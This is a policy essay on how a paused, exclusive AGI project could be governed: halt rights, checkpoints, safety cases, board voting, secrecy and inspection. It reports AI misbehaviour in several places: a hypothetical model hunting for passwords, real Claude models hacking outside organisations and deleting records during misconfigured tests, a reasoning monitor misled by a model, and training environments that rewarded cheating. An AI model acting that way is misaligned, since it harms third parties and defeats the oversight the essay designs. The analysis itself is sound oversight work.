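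## Deciding what the project may build and when it must stop

Whoever owns the project, its charter has to set out what the staff may build, what evidence they need before each step and who can make them stop. The MAGIC proposal has a cautious mandate but almost no procedures. A 2025 design for an American AGI project has detailed procedures, but the project's purpose is to reach AGI before the country's rivals do. A project under a pause could combine MAGIC's mandate with the American procedures, though it might then be stopped much of the time.

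### MAGIC's mandate

MAGIC's mandate is to build provably safe systems that match existing ones, expand slowly from there, and stop whenever its staff cannot prove a system safe. Hausenloy and colleagues want the project to replace today's large, opaque models with designs that people can inspect and whose abilities have known limits. One early idea they mention, cognitive emulation, would make a system reason in humanlike steps so that people could predict what it can't do. Another, the open agency model, would separate a system's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. They call the performance that such designs give up a "safety tax".

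GPT-4, the proposal's starting point, is now far behind the best models. A project founded today could follow the mandate and build a safer system at GPT-4's level. It could instead take over a company's strongest model and try to make it safe afterwards. That would be quicker, but the project would start with the kind of system MAGIC was designed to avoid.

Isolation would also make it harder to discover what a model can do. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of its abilities, and they cite this as evidence of how poorly anyone understands opaque models. MAGIC would not have a million users, so its staff would have to find those abilities themselves before taking the next step.

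The mandate also omits most of what a manager would need to know. It does not specify who would judge whether a proof is good enough, or how large a "slow" step may be. The proposal calls for ways to abort a training run that shows signs of dangerous abilities, but does not identify who would give the order.

### Reports, tripwires and the right to halt a run

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) fills many of these gaps. After interviewing specialists in AI safety and governance, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed seven safety features for a future in which the US government has taken direct control of American AGI development. Hastings-Woodhouse does not assume that other countries have paused, and takes no position on whether the government should centralise the work.

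The procedure starts with compulsory reports. Technical teams would test their models and report the results at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list or effective compute grew by a set factor. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in methods. A training run that uses four times as many operations as the last one, with methods twice as efficient, has eight times the effective compute. In 2025, OpenAI's policy called for new tests after every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase.

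Some abilities, such as guiding an amateur through designing and deploying a biological weapon, would be tripwires. If a model reached one, development or use would have to stop until the project had effective safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports well before a model reached a tripwire, to leave a margin for error. Good tests for such abilities would be expensive, and many existing tests measured much easier tasks. If it became clear that researchers could not develop reliable tests soon, that alone should trigger a pause.

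Urgent warnings would go to the president and the relevant teams at the same time. The precedent is CRITIC, a system for sending critical intelligence to the White House. In its first year, around 1960, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

A junior technician who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run immediately by instructing just one person, a point of contact who would carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns in this post and have no dealings with the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. After the halt, the technician would have perhaps an hour to justify it in writing to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior government official would hear of it within several more hours. Longer halts would need more senior approval, and the board would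 have the final say on resuming.

Toyota has a similar rule, under which anyone on a production line can pull a cord to stop it. A saboteur could abuse this power. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker rule that would let staff only request a halt, but calls immediate authority the most cautious choice because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within hours or minutes. A false alarm would cause little delay, since one lost hour is about 0.05% of a twelve-week training run.

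The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. The order would go through the point of contact, because an air gap would separate the data centres from outside networks and rule out a remote switch. For the same reason, the kill switches that Forethought's plan would give each founding government would need trusted people at every site to operate them.

Staff with less urgent concerns would use a dissent channel modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants. Three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would review each objection. The employee could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal. The process is supposed to settle the disagreement. Dissenters would still need protection under whistleblower law, since agencies have sometimes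 retaliated against them despite rules against it.

### Four checkpoints and a board

Halts deal with dangers that somebody notices. Checkpoints are for the ones nobody has noticed yet. At each checkpoint the work stops automatically, and the technical team has to persuade a board before it can continue. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four:

| Checkpoint | What the board would be approving |
|---|---|
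| Before pre-training | The plan for the main training run, in which the model learns from a huge body of data |
| After pre-training | Post-training, which improves the model at particular tasks and adds safety features |
| Before internal deployment | Use of the finished model by the project's own staff, perhaps for some purposes only |
| Before each expansion of permissions | Access to further systems, data or computing power |

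None of these involves releasing the model to the public, because a model could escape, or a spy could steal it, well before then.

The team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes this from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. A safety case assesses one system, while a framework describes how an organisation manages risk in general. The team can give the safety case to an outside auditor as well as to the people making the decision. The burden of proof is on the team, so if it cannot show that a model is safe enough for the stated use, it may not use the model that way, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

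The board would also set the acceptable level of risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the NRC's requirement that a reactor design be shown to have an expected rate of less than one large core meltdown every 10,000 years. Nuclear engineers can estimate this rate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable data, so their estimates would rest mostly on judgement.

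A limit on the risk of each decision would not be enough, because small risks add up. If the board accepted a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each of the four checkpoints, and the project took five models through all of them, the twenty approvals would carry a combined risk of about 2%. The charter should therefore set a risk limit for the whole project and have the board count the risk of each approval against it.

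Civilians would lead the board, and its members would be technical experts with full votes. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts it with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the American government on the atomic bomb and consulted four physicists but gave them no vote. Congress would give the board legal power to forbid a training run or a use of a model. The president might appoint its members and the Senate confirm them, as they do for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Qualified members would be hard to find, since a distinguished record in machine learning doesn't prove that someone understands catastrophic risk.

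A simple majority would be enough for easily reversed decisions, such as approving a new test. Passing a checkpoint or resuming training after a pause would take a supermajority. The board would judge only technical safety, while elected leaders and diplomats would decide how to use a model or what to tell other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that this boundary is blurred, because fear of a rival can change how much risk seems acceptable.

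Two other groups would supply the board with information. An internal audit team would look for weaknesses in the safety rules and check that staff follow them. A risk team would estimate the chance of each possible disaster at every checkpoint, but would have no part in deciding whether to go ahead.

The remaining features concern more than individual models. An intelligence division would follow other countries' progress and prepare for crises. A separate research programme, perhaps in a national laboratory, would develop ways to verify an international agreement. The project would also have a plan for using AI systems as researchers, with a hard limit on how much they could speed up its work. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if AI made research thirty times faster, people might need to spend thirty times as many hours reviewing it.

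Limiting the project to work that human reviewers can keep up with conflicts with the best argument for exempting it from the pause. Kokotajlo's hope for alignment rests on a vast number of AI systems that do research and think a hundred times faster than people. Most of that speed would be lost if they had to wait for human reviewers. The project would have to either let AI systems check each other's work, which requires trusting the checkers, or accept progress at close to human speed.

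### What a pause changes

The American project would be trying to reach AGI before China. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if tests were inconclusive, its leaders might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear of falling behind. But under a working pause, nobody could legally overtake the project, and refusing to let it continue past a checkpoint would mainly delay it.

Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports the company's argument that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. Williams and Freund had already thought an actual pause unlikely, and they note that the commitment was always conditional, because the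 old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Giving the government project a monopoly would remove the competitive reason for abandoning such a rule. It would also make the rule more important, because no other developer would be working at that level to reveal the project's mistakes.

Under a pause, the intelligence division would look for hidden projects instead of following open competitors, and its reports would become the strongest argument for hurrying. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress, and wants the division kept strictly apart from the people building AGI. The several governments that own the project should each be able to examine the evidence before the board hears that a rival is close.

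Under a pause, the treaty could also cap what the project itself may build, a limit that the national design lacks. The board could not then approve a larger model, however good its safety case. Governments would decide separately whether to lift the global limit for everyone.

### One model before a nine-member board

This example follows an imaginary model through the whole procedure. The board has nine members, and six must agree before the team can pass a checkpoint or resume training after a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse specifies neither number. The model has eight times the effective compute of the one before it, and pre-training takes twelve weeks.

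| Time | Event | Who acts or decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Checkpoint before pre-training | Board | Approved, 8–1 |
| Weeks 4, 7 and 13 | Reports at two, four and eight times the last model's effective compute | Technical and risk teams | In week 7 the model shows a listed chemistry skill, below the tripwire |
| Week 15 | Checkpoint before post-training | Board | Approved, 7–2 |
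| Week 18, 02:10 | Alarm | Junior engineer and point of contact | Training stops at 02:15 |
| Week 18, 03:10 | Written justification | Compliance and risk teams | They find the threat credible |
| Week 18, 08:00 | Referral to the board and a senior official | Board | The halt continues |
| Week 21 | Request to resume | Board | Refused, with five in favour and four against |
| Week 26 | Second request | Board | Approved, 7–2 |
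| Week 36 | Checkpoint before internal deployment | Board | Approved for safety research, 6–3, and refused for other research |
| Week 50 | Request for wider permissions | Board | Refused, with five in favour and four against |

The team reports each time effective compute doubles from the previous model's level, which happens a quarter of the way through pre-training, halfway through and at the end. If it reported at each fourfold increase instead, the only compute report would come in week 7. The chemistry skill is still below the tripwire, so it does not stop the run, but the team has to address it in its week 15 safety case.

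In week 18, a night-shift engineer notices that the model has begun searching for passwords it doesn't need for its task. The engineer calls the point of contact, who stops the run without asking whether the concern is justified. The engineer cannot prolong the halt alone, and the engineer's manager cannot end it.

In the week 21 vote, most of the board wants to resume, but the supermajority rule lets four doubters keep the model stopped without having to prove that it is dangerous. The team goes back to a copy saved before the searches began, repairs the exercises that had rewarded the searches, and writes a new safety case. This persuades two of the doubters.

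In week 30 a researcher complains that the tests in the new safety case are too easy. Nothing dangerous is about to happen, so the complaint goes through the dissent channel. A representative presents the argument to the panel without naming the researcher. The panel agrees, and the team spends another month on harder tests before returning to the board.

By week 50 the staff want the model to start its own experiments on the project's chips. The board votes against this and the project's director cannot overrule it, so the model's permissions do not change. Elected leaders can stop the work at any time, but they cannot order the board to approve the experiments. They also had the authority from the start to decide whether to tell other governments about the alarm in week 18.

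How much protection does the higher threshold give? Suppose each member judges a model correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. The figure is invented, but it shows the trade-off:

| Votes needed out of nine | Chance of approving an unsafe model | Chance of refusing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 54% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 80% |

Requiring six votes instead of five cuts the chance of a dangerous approval by about three quarters and nearly triples the chance of a needless refusal. That trade is worthwhile during a pause, when a team that loses a vote can improve its case and try again. But the members would not judge independently, because they would all read the same safety case, written by the same team from the same tests. If the evidence misled all of them, even a unanimous vote would give no protection. Having its own staff to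 test the models would help the board more than requiring a seventh vote.

### When nobody can write the safety case

A project that followed these rules strictly might stop for years. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the time, and that watertight cases might still be impossible when developers were ready to train such models. The report concludes that following the procedure would in effect delay AGI until researchers made new scientific breakthroughs.

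MAGIC would face the same problem sooner, because its staff would have to prove their systems safe, while the American team would only have to show that the risk was below an agreed level. If a charter copied the word "provably" from MAGIC, the project might never get past its first task. A numerical limit on risk is easier to meet only because the board can rely on estimates that nobody can check.

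A long stop would bring the exclusive project close to the full halt that MIRI wants, but with a large staff and an expensive site. Its researchers could still study existing models, develop better tests and work on the designs that the MAGIC paper favours. But supporters wanted an exemption partly because a long wait is itself risky. Governments should decide before the project opens how many years without progress they would tolerate and what they would do after that, because once the project is stuck, the easiest response will be to lower the standard.

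Safety engineers object instead that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without the practices that made it work. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers there keep each one up to date from the start of design until the system is retired. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. Developers then call a model safe because their tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence.

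Hastings-Woodhouse partly answers this criticism by putting the earliest checkpoint before training begins, when the team can still change its design. But Feakins and colleagues also object to making a separate safety case for each stage, because choices made at one stage affect the others. The project could instead keep one safety case for each model and revise it at every checkpoint, so the board could see which earlier assumptions had turned out wrong.

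They also warn of "paper safety", in which writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what managers have already decided. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly objects that asking researchers to argue for a model's safety would distort their thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Safety cases should work that way, but a team that has spent a year on a model will want to conclude that it is safe. The board can compare the builders' argument with the risk team's independent estimate.

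### Reasons to keep going

A pause would remove the project's competitors, but many people would still want the project to continue. Its researchers would have joined to build advanced AI, and few would be happy to wait a decade. The sponsoring governments would have paid for data centres that stood half idle, and some of their leaders would have promised new medicines. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the incentives within such an organisation to favour people whose safety assessments are less conservative.

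Strict rules can even make the assessments worse. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company said this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed the threshold, and cited that as another reason for changing the policy. A monopoly would have the same incentive, because a tripwire would stop its only work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reducing this problem by separating the people who estimate risk from those who decide what to do about it. In 1983, the US National Research Council recommended a clear distinction between these two jobs in a report mainly about hazardous chemicals, but it did not recommend giving them to separate staff, because this might hinder communication.

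Warnings can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated system that flags faulty training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks), including some that rewarded the model for cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. At the time, Anthropic was creating new environments faster than it could check them.

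The same account shows that a developer can stop when it finds a specific fault. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model began finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of those in use, and restored the faulty ones only after repairing them. These halts are encouraging because the company ordered them while competing with others. But they were short, and the staff knew roughly what they had to fix. It would be much harder for a developer to stop for years on the grounds that nobody knew how to show the next model was safe.

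A charter can reduce the pressure by ensuring that the project's budget and salaries don't depend on passing checkpoints and that staff have useful work to do during a halt. It should also bar anyone who promised a result by a certain date from voting on whether the model is safe.

### A builder that is also the regulator

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and a 1954 law required it both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to inhibit the industry's growth, which was hard to do in a new industry. Critics came to see the two jobs as a conflict of interest.

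The AEC had moved its regulatory staff to a separate location in 1963, but they still answered to the same commissioners. It took an act of Congress, signed by President Gerald Ford on October 11, 1974, to divide the agency and end the twenty-year conflict. The two successors began work on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC took over regulation under five commissioners, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development.

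MAGIC would recreate the conflict in a stronger form. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the consortium lower the compute limit over time as training methods become more efficient. The only body allowed to build advanced AI would then help decide what everyone else may build. It would also judge its own proofs of safety, since the proposal includes no separate board to do so.

Hastings-Woodhouse separates the builders from a board that approves their work, and considers two American models for that board. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the government's nuclear weapons sites. The Department of Energy must give it access and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make binding rules and refuse a licence. An AGI board would need powers like the NRC's, because a project under pressure could ignore advice.

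Legal power would not guarantee the board's independence. The NRC oversees dozens of power stations, so it can reject one without shutting down the industry. The AGI board would have only one project. If it kept refusing, the project might close, and the board would have nothing to do. Its members would also depend on the project for information and probably know many of the staff personally. The body that polices the treaty could appoint the members and pay for their own team of testers, so that their jobs did not depend on the project's success. Even then, the governments behind the treaty could fill the board with loyal members, and voting rules cannot remove that danger.

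Lilienthal's group wanted its inspectors to keep up with the science. To do the same, the board's testers would need to run their own experiments on the project's models. This would not recreate the AEC's conflict of interest as long as the testers did not have to meet targets for building anything.

### Tests that reached the real world

The last three checkpoints control what happens to a model after testing, but in 2026 some of the tests themselves caused harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

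In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment that included a fourth case. An outside partner had built all of the tests, and in each one the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the partner's test environments were misconfigured and connected to the real internet.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted records. Anthropic judged the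 behaviour reckless, but found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they had done.

The checkpoints might not have prevented these incidents. Three of the models were versions of Claude that Anthropic was evaluating before release, and such testing would fall between two of the board's votes. A charter should treat a test that involves hacking or other dangerous skills as an expansion of the model's permissions, and require approval for the test environment as well as the model. After the incidents, Anthropic asked its partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment has no outside connection. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, before the real test begins. An exclusive project that relied on contractors would have to hold them to the same rules as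 its own staff.

The right to halt a run would not have helped either, because nobody was watching closely enough to use it. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. One took place in January, and Anthropic did not discover it until August. The company has since built a system that detects an attempt to escape, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Toyota's production lines are similar: the machines stop themselves when something goes wrong, and workers can also stop the line by pulling a cord. The AGI project would need both automatic stops and people who can halt a run, but automatic monitors can fail. Anthropic found that one type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

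Anthropic also reported that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. More generally, developers have found that a model's performance in tests does not reliably predict how it will behave in use. Good test results alone are therefore weak grounds for approving a model. At each checkpoint, the board should ask what the model could do if the results were wrong, and refuse any permission that could then lead to a disaster the project's staff could not contain.

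## Deciding what to keep secret and who may inspect

An exclusive project would have to protect its work from thieves and still show enough of it for the board, the treaty's inspectors and the public to judge whether it is safe. These aims conflict because anyone who inspects secret work can also leak it.

The project would have three kinds of secret: model weights, methods, and dangerous outputs. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model immediately and train away its safeguards. Methods are the techniques and practical knowledge used to build a model, including ways to build it with less compute. Outputs can be dangerous if, for instance, they explain how to make a pathogen or disable a power grid. Such an output might fit on one page, and a thief could use it without the model or any chips.

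### Why a leak of methods could undo the pause

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares stealing methods with stealing weights. Stolen weights give the thief one working model, whereas a stolen method can't be run but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A thief without chips, data and engineers could make little use of the method, but could sell it to someone better equipped.

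Under a pause, a buyer of leaked methods might not need many chips. Suppose the project spends several years finding methods that cut the compute needed for a given capability a hundredfold. A model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 10²⁴, which is within the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would need 32 years to train that model with the old methods and less than four months with the new ones. Governments can respond to gradual, public progress by lowering the limit each year, but a leak would deliver years of progress at once, possibly without inspectors knowing.

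Stolen methods would also stay valuable for longer than they do now. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give a developer an advantage for only a few weeks, because competitors discover the same thing or something better. Competitors would make those discoveries much more slowly if the law had stopped most of their research.

Methods are the hardest of the three to guard. Weights are a very large file that can stay on a few servers, but a training method may exist in code, in a design document and in the memories of everyone who uses it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Specialists in AI and security at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said an idea like the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the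 most capable states.

### How much security the project would need

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be one of the most secure facilities on Earth. They suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Besides an air gap, the facility would have guards, cameras and biometric locks. Each group of scientists would know only what its own work required. Scientists would undergo strict background checks and continued monitoring of their private lives. They would also sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty, and promise not to work on similar AI projects after leaving.

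The promise about later work would be hard to enforce. A researcher who leaves still knows the methods, and a court cannot stop someone who has moved to a country outside the treaty.

This list does not specify how strong each measure has to be. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides a scale of five security levels, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the last. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 deals with criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. An exclusive project would need level 5, because it would hold something that every major power wanted and none could lawfully build alone.

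Nobody can promise that level 5 will work. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of requirements published in 2026, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Attackers are also improving, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level partly because AI models will help less well-funded attackers.

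Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply a similar scale to methods. Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and level 3 adds formal rules for classifying data, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and separate internal networks. Levels 4 and 5 would change how researchers live and work, requiring isolated buildings shielded against eavesdropping on electronic signals, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on travel and communication. A company might need government help to do some of this. A public project would have that help, but secure buildings, vetting and trustworthy suppliers could still take years to arrange.

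An exclusive project should protect its methods at least as strongly as its weights, because a leak of its methods would make the ban harder to enforce everywhere. Another developer may protect its weights more strongly if it thinks thieves are more likely to want them.

### The Manhattan Project's record

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. The project did keep its secret from the public. Most of its workers did not know what they were making, and most Americans first heard of the atomic bomb when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945.

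Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium weapon in 1945. Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist, separately passed on information about the same design, so Soviet scientists could compare the two accounts. They tested a close copy in August 1949. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and the United States never prosecuted Hall.

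The Manhattan Project kept the bomb secret from millions of people who could not have built one, but not from the Soviet Union, which could. An AI project might easily repeat this pattern. The precedent for limiting what each scientist knows is also discouraging. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted strict limits, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss the whole design with each other. This helped them solve closely connected problems, but it also gave the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs a wide view of the work.

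The number of people who know a secret matters as much as how carefully the project selects them, because small chances of a leak add up, just as the risks of building several models do. If 2,000 cleared staff each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak in five years is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. All the figures in the table are invented.

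| People who know the secret | Yearly chance that each leaks it | Years | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 1% |

Compartments would reduce the damage from a leak more than the chance of one. If ten groups of 200 people each knew a tenth of a method, there would still be a 63% chance that something leaked within five years, but only a 9.5% chance that any particular tenth did. Some people would have to know how the parts fit together. If there were 20 of them, the chance that one of them leaked the whole method would be about 1%.

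A rate of 1 in 10,000 may be optimistic. Historians have identified at least four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, which had a few thousand workers and had been open for less than three years when the war ended. That is several times the rate in the example, and it excludes careless talk, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also consider a major risk.

The charter should include a plan for what happens after a leak. The project would have to immediately tell the treaty body which methods had leaked, so that governments could lower the compute limit and search for smaller clusters. If managers hid a leak to protect their reputations, inspectors would not know to look for those smaller clusters.

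### One target instead of several

Merging several laboratories might make secrets easier to protect. Hadshar and Davidson point out in a note for Forethought that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security and better access to government expertise.

However, a single project would be a more attractive target, and rivals might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of people and buildings, so a project bigger than all the laboratories it replaced could be easier to break into. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would make theft harder but strengthen the motive for it, and they do not know which effect would be larger. They expect a merger to improve protection against weaker thieves more than against China, which has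 both the skill and the strongest motive.

A pause would make the motive to steal the project's secrets even stronger. A government that is behind today can spend more on its own laboratories, but under a pause it could catch up only through theft or a secret programme. Sharing ownership of the project would leave fewer governments with a reason to steal, but each new partner would add to the number of people who know the secrets.

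Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that developers should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. He spoke as a private citizen in an interview by Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). He sees about a one in three chance that developers will build superintelligence within a year if they do not slow down. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal the system or the techniques behind it. China might then have it too, and competition would keep the company from slowing down, even if it saw its own models going wrong.

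Christiano's argument is about competing companies, but it also applies to an exclusive project. The board can safely withhold approval of a model for a year only if nobody else is using a stolen copy. The charter could therefore add a new first checkpoint, forbidding work above the limit until professional attackers have tried and failed to steal a decoy model and a decoy method. This might delay the project by several years, during which its staff could work on models below the limit.

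In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the message as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. An exclusive project could not wait for alignment to be ready if its purpose was to solve alignment with more advanced models, but it could meet the security condition before building any.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy would remove most of the project's informed critics. Hadshar and Davidson note that competition can now encourage companies to examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A monopoly would have no competitors to do this, and secrecy would keep independent researchers from examining its models.

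Safety research would probably slow down too. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many groups trying different approaches would make faster progress than one central project. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but a network would be harder to secure than a single project. Compartments slow work even inside one building, because a researcher trying to find out why a model lies may need to know how another group trained it. Plan A's policy of open research would avoid most of these problems.

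In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) also objects to private evidence on the grounds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can work in private because their profession has agreed on what counts as sound accounts, but inspectors of an AI project have no comparable standard. Researchers cannot develop one if they never see the evidence on which inspectors base their judgements. Confidential inspection of an exclusive project therefore could not fully replace publication, however good the inspectors were.

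Secrecy would make the project harder for elected politicians to control. In 1943 the Secretary of War asked Harry Truman, then a senator leading an investigation into war spending, not to look into the Manhattan Project, and Truman agreed. He did not receive a full briefing on the bomb until April 1945, 13 days into his presidency. He then had about three months to decide how to use it, on the advice of people who had spent years building it.

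### METR's inspection of Anthropic

A recent inspection shows how much outsiders can learn when the developer decides what they may publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included interviews with about fifteen employees and a review of internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

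METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, and it published a table describing what was missing.

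The inspectors also saw a private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but "about two" would have given readers a better understanding of the situation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's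 early warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have compared the two versions of the report without access to the private one.

Legislators have had less success. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full assessment in November. White (2026), the company's head for Britain and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the cuts made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that the reasons for not publishing the assessment did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He gave the company until December 11 to send a copy on those terms.

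Byrne's distinction is sound for an exclusive project. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors would matter less under a pause, since nobody could lawfully compete above the limit, but the worry about helping cheats would matter more. The charter should give inspectors a legal right of access and let them describe whatever the project removes from their reports. If the inspectors and the project disagree about a cut, someone outside the project should decide. Certain legislators in every owning country should also be able to read the full reports in a secure room.

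Letting more people read the project's secrets would give thieves more ways to reach them, and inspectors are targets too. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. The second attempt failed, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. The project's inspectors should work at its site, on its computers, and take no technical files home.

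### A rule for publishing, showing and withholding

The charter could settle most cases with two questions. Would publishing this help anyone build a forbidden model or harm large numbers of people? If not, the project publishes it. If so, does an inspector need it to check that the project is safe and within its limits? If so, inspectors may see it at the site. Otherwise, only the staff who work with it may. The results might look like this:

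| Material | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Accidents, risk estimates and the board's votes | Everyone |
| Total chips and compute used | Everyone, with detailed logs for inspectors |
| Safety cases | Everyone, with any cuts marked, and inspectors in full |
| Training methods and code | Inspectors at the site |
| Weights | No outsider may copy them, but inspectors may test the model at the site |
| Instructions for weapons of mass destruction | A few specialists, with inspectors told only what the model was able to do |

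The project should have to justify each secret to an office that does not report to its director, and every secret should expire after a few years unless that office renews it. The charter should also forbid secrecy that merely hides mistakes. A 2009 US executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but the same officials usually decide whether they have complied.

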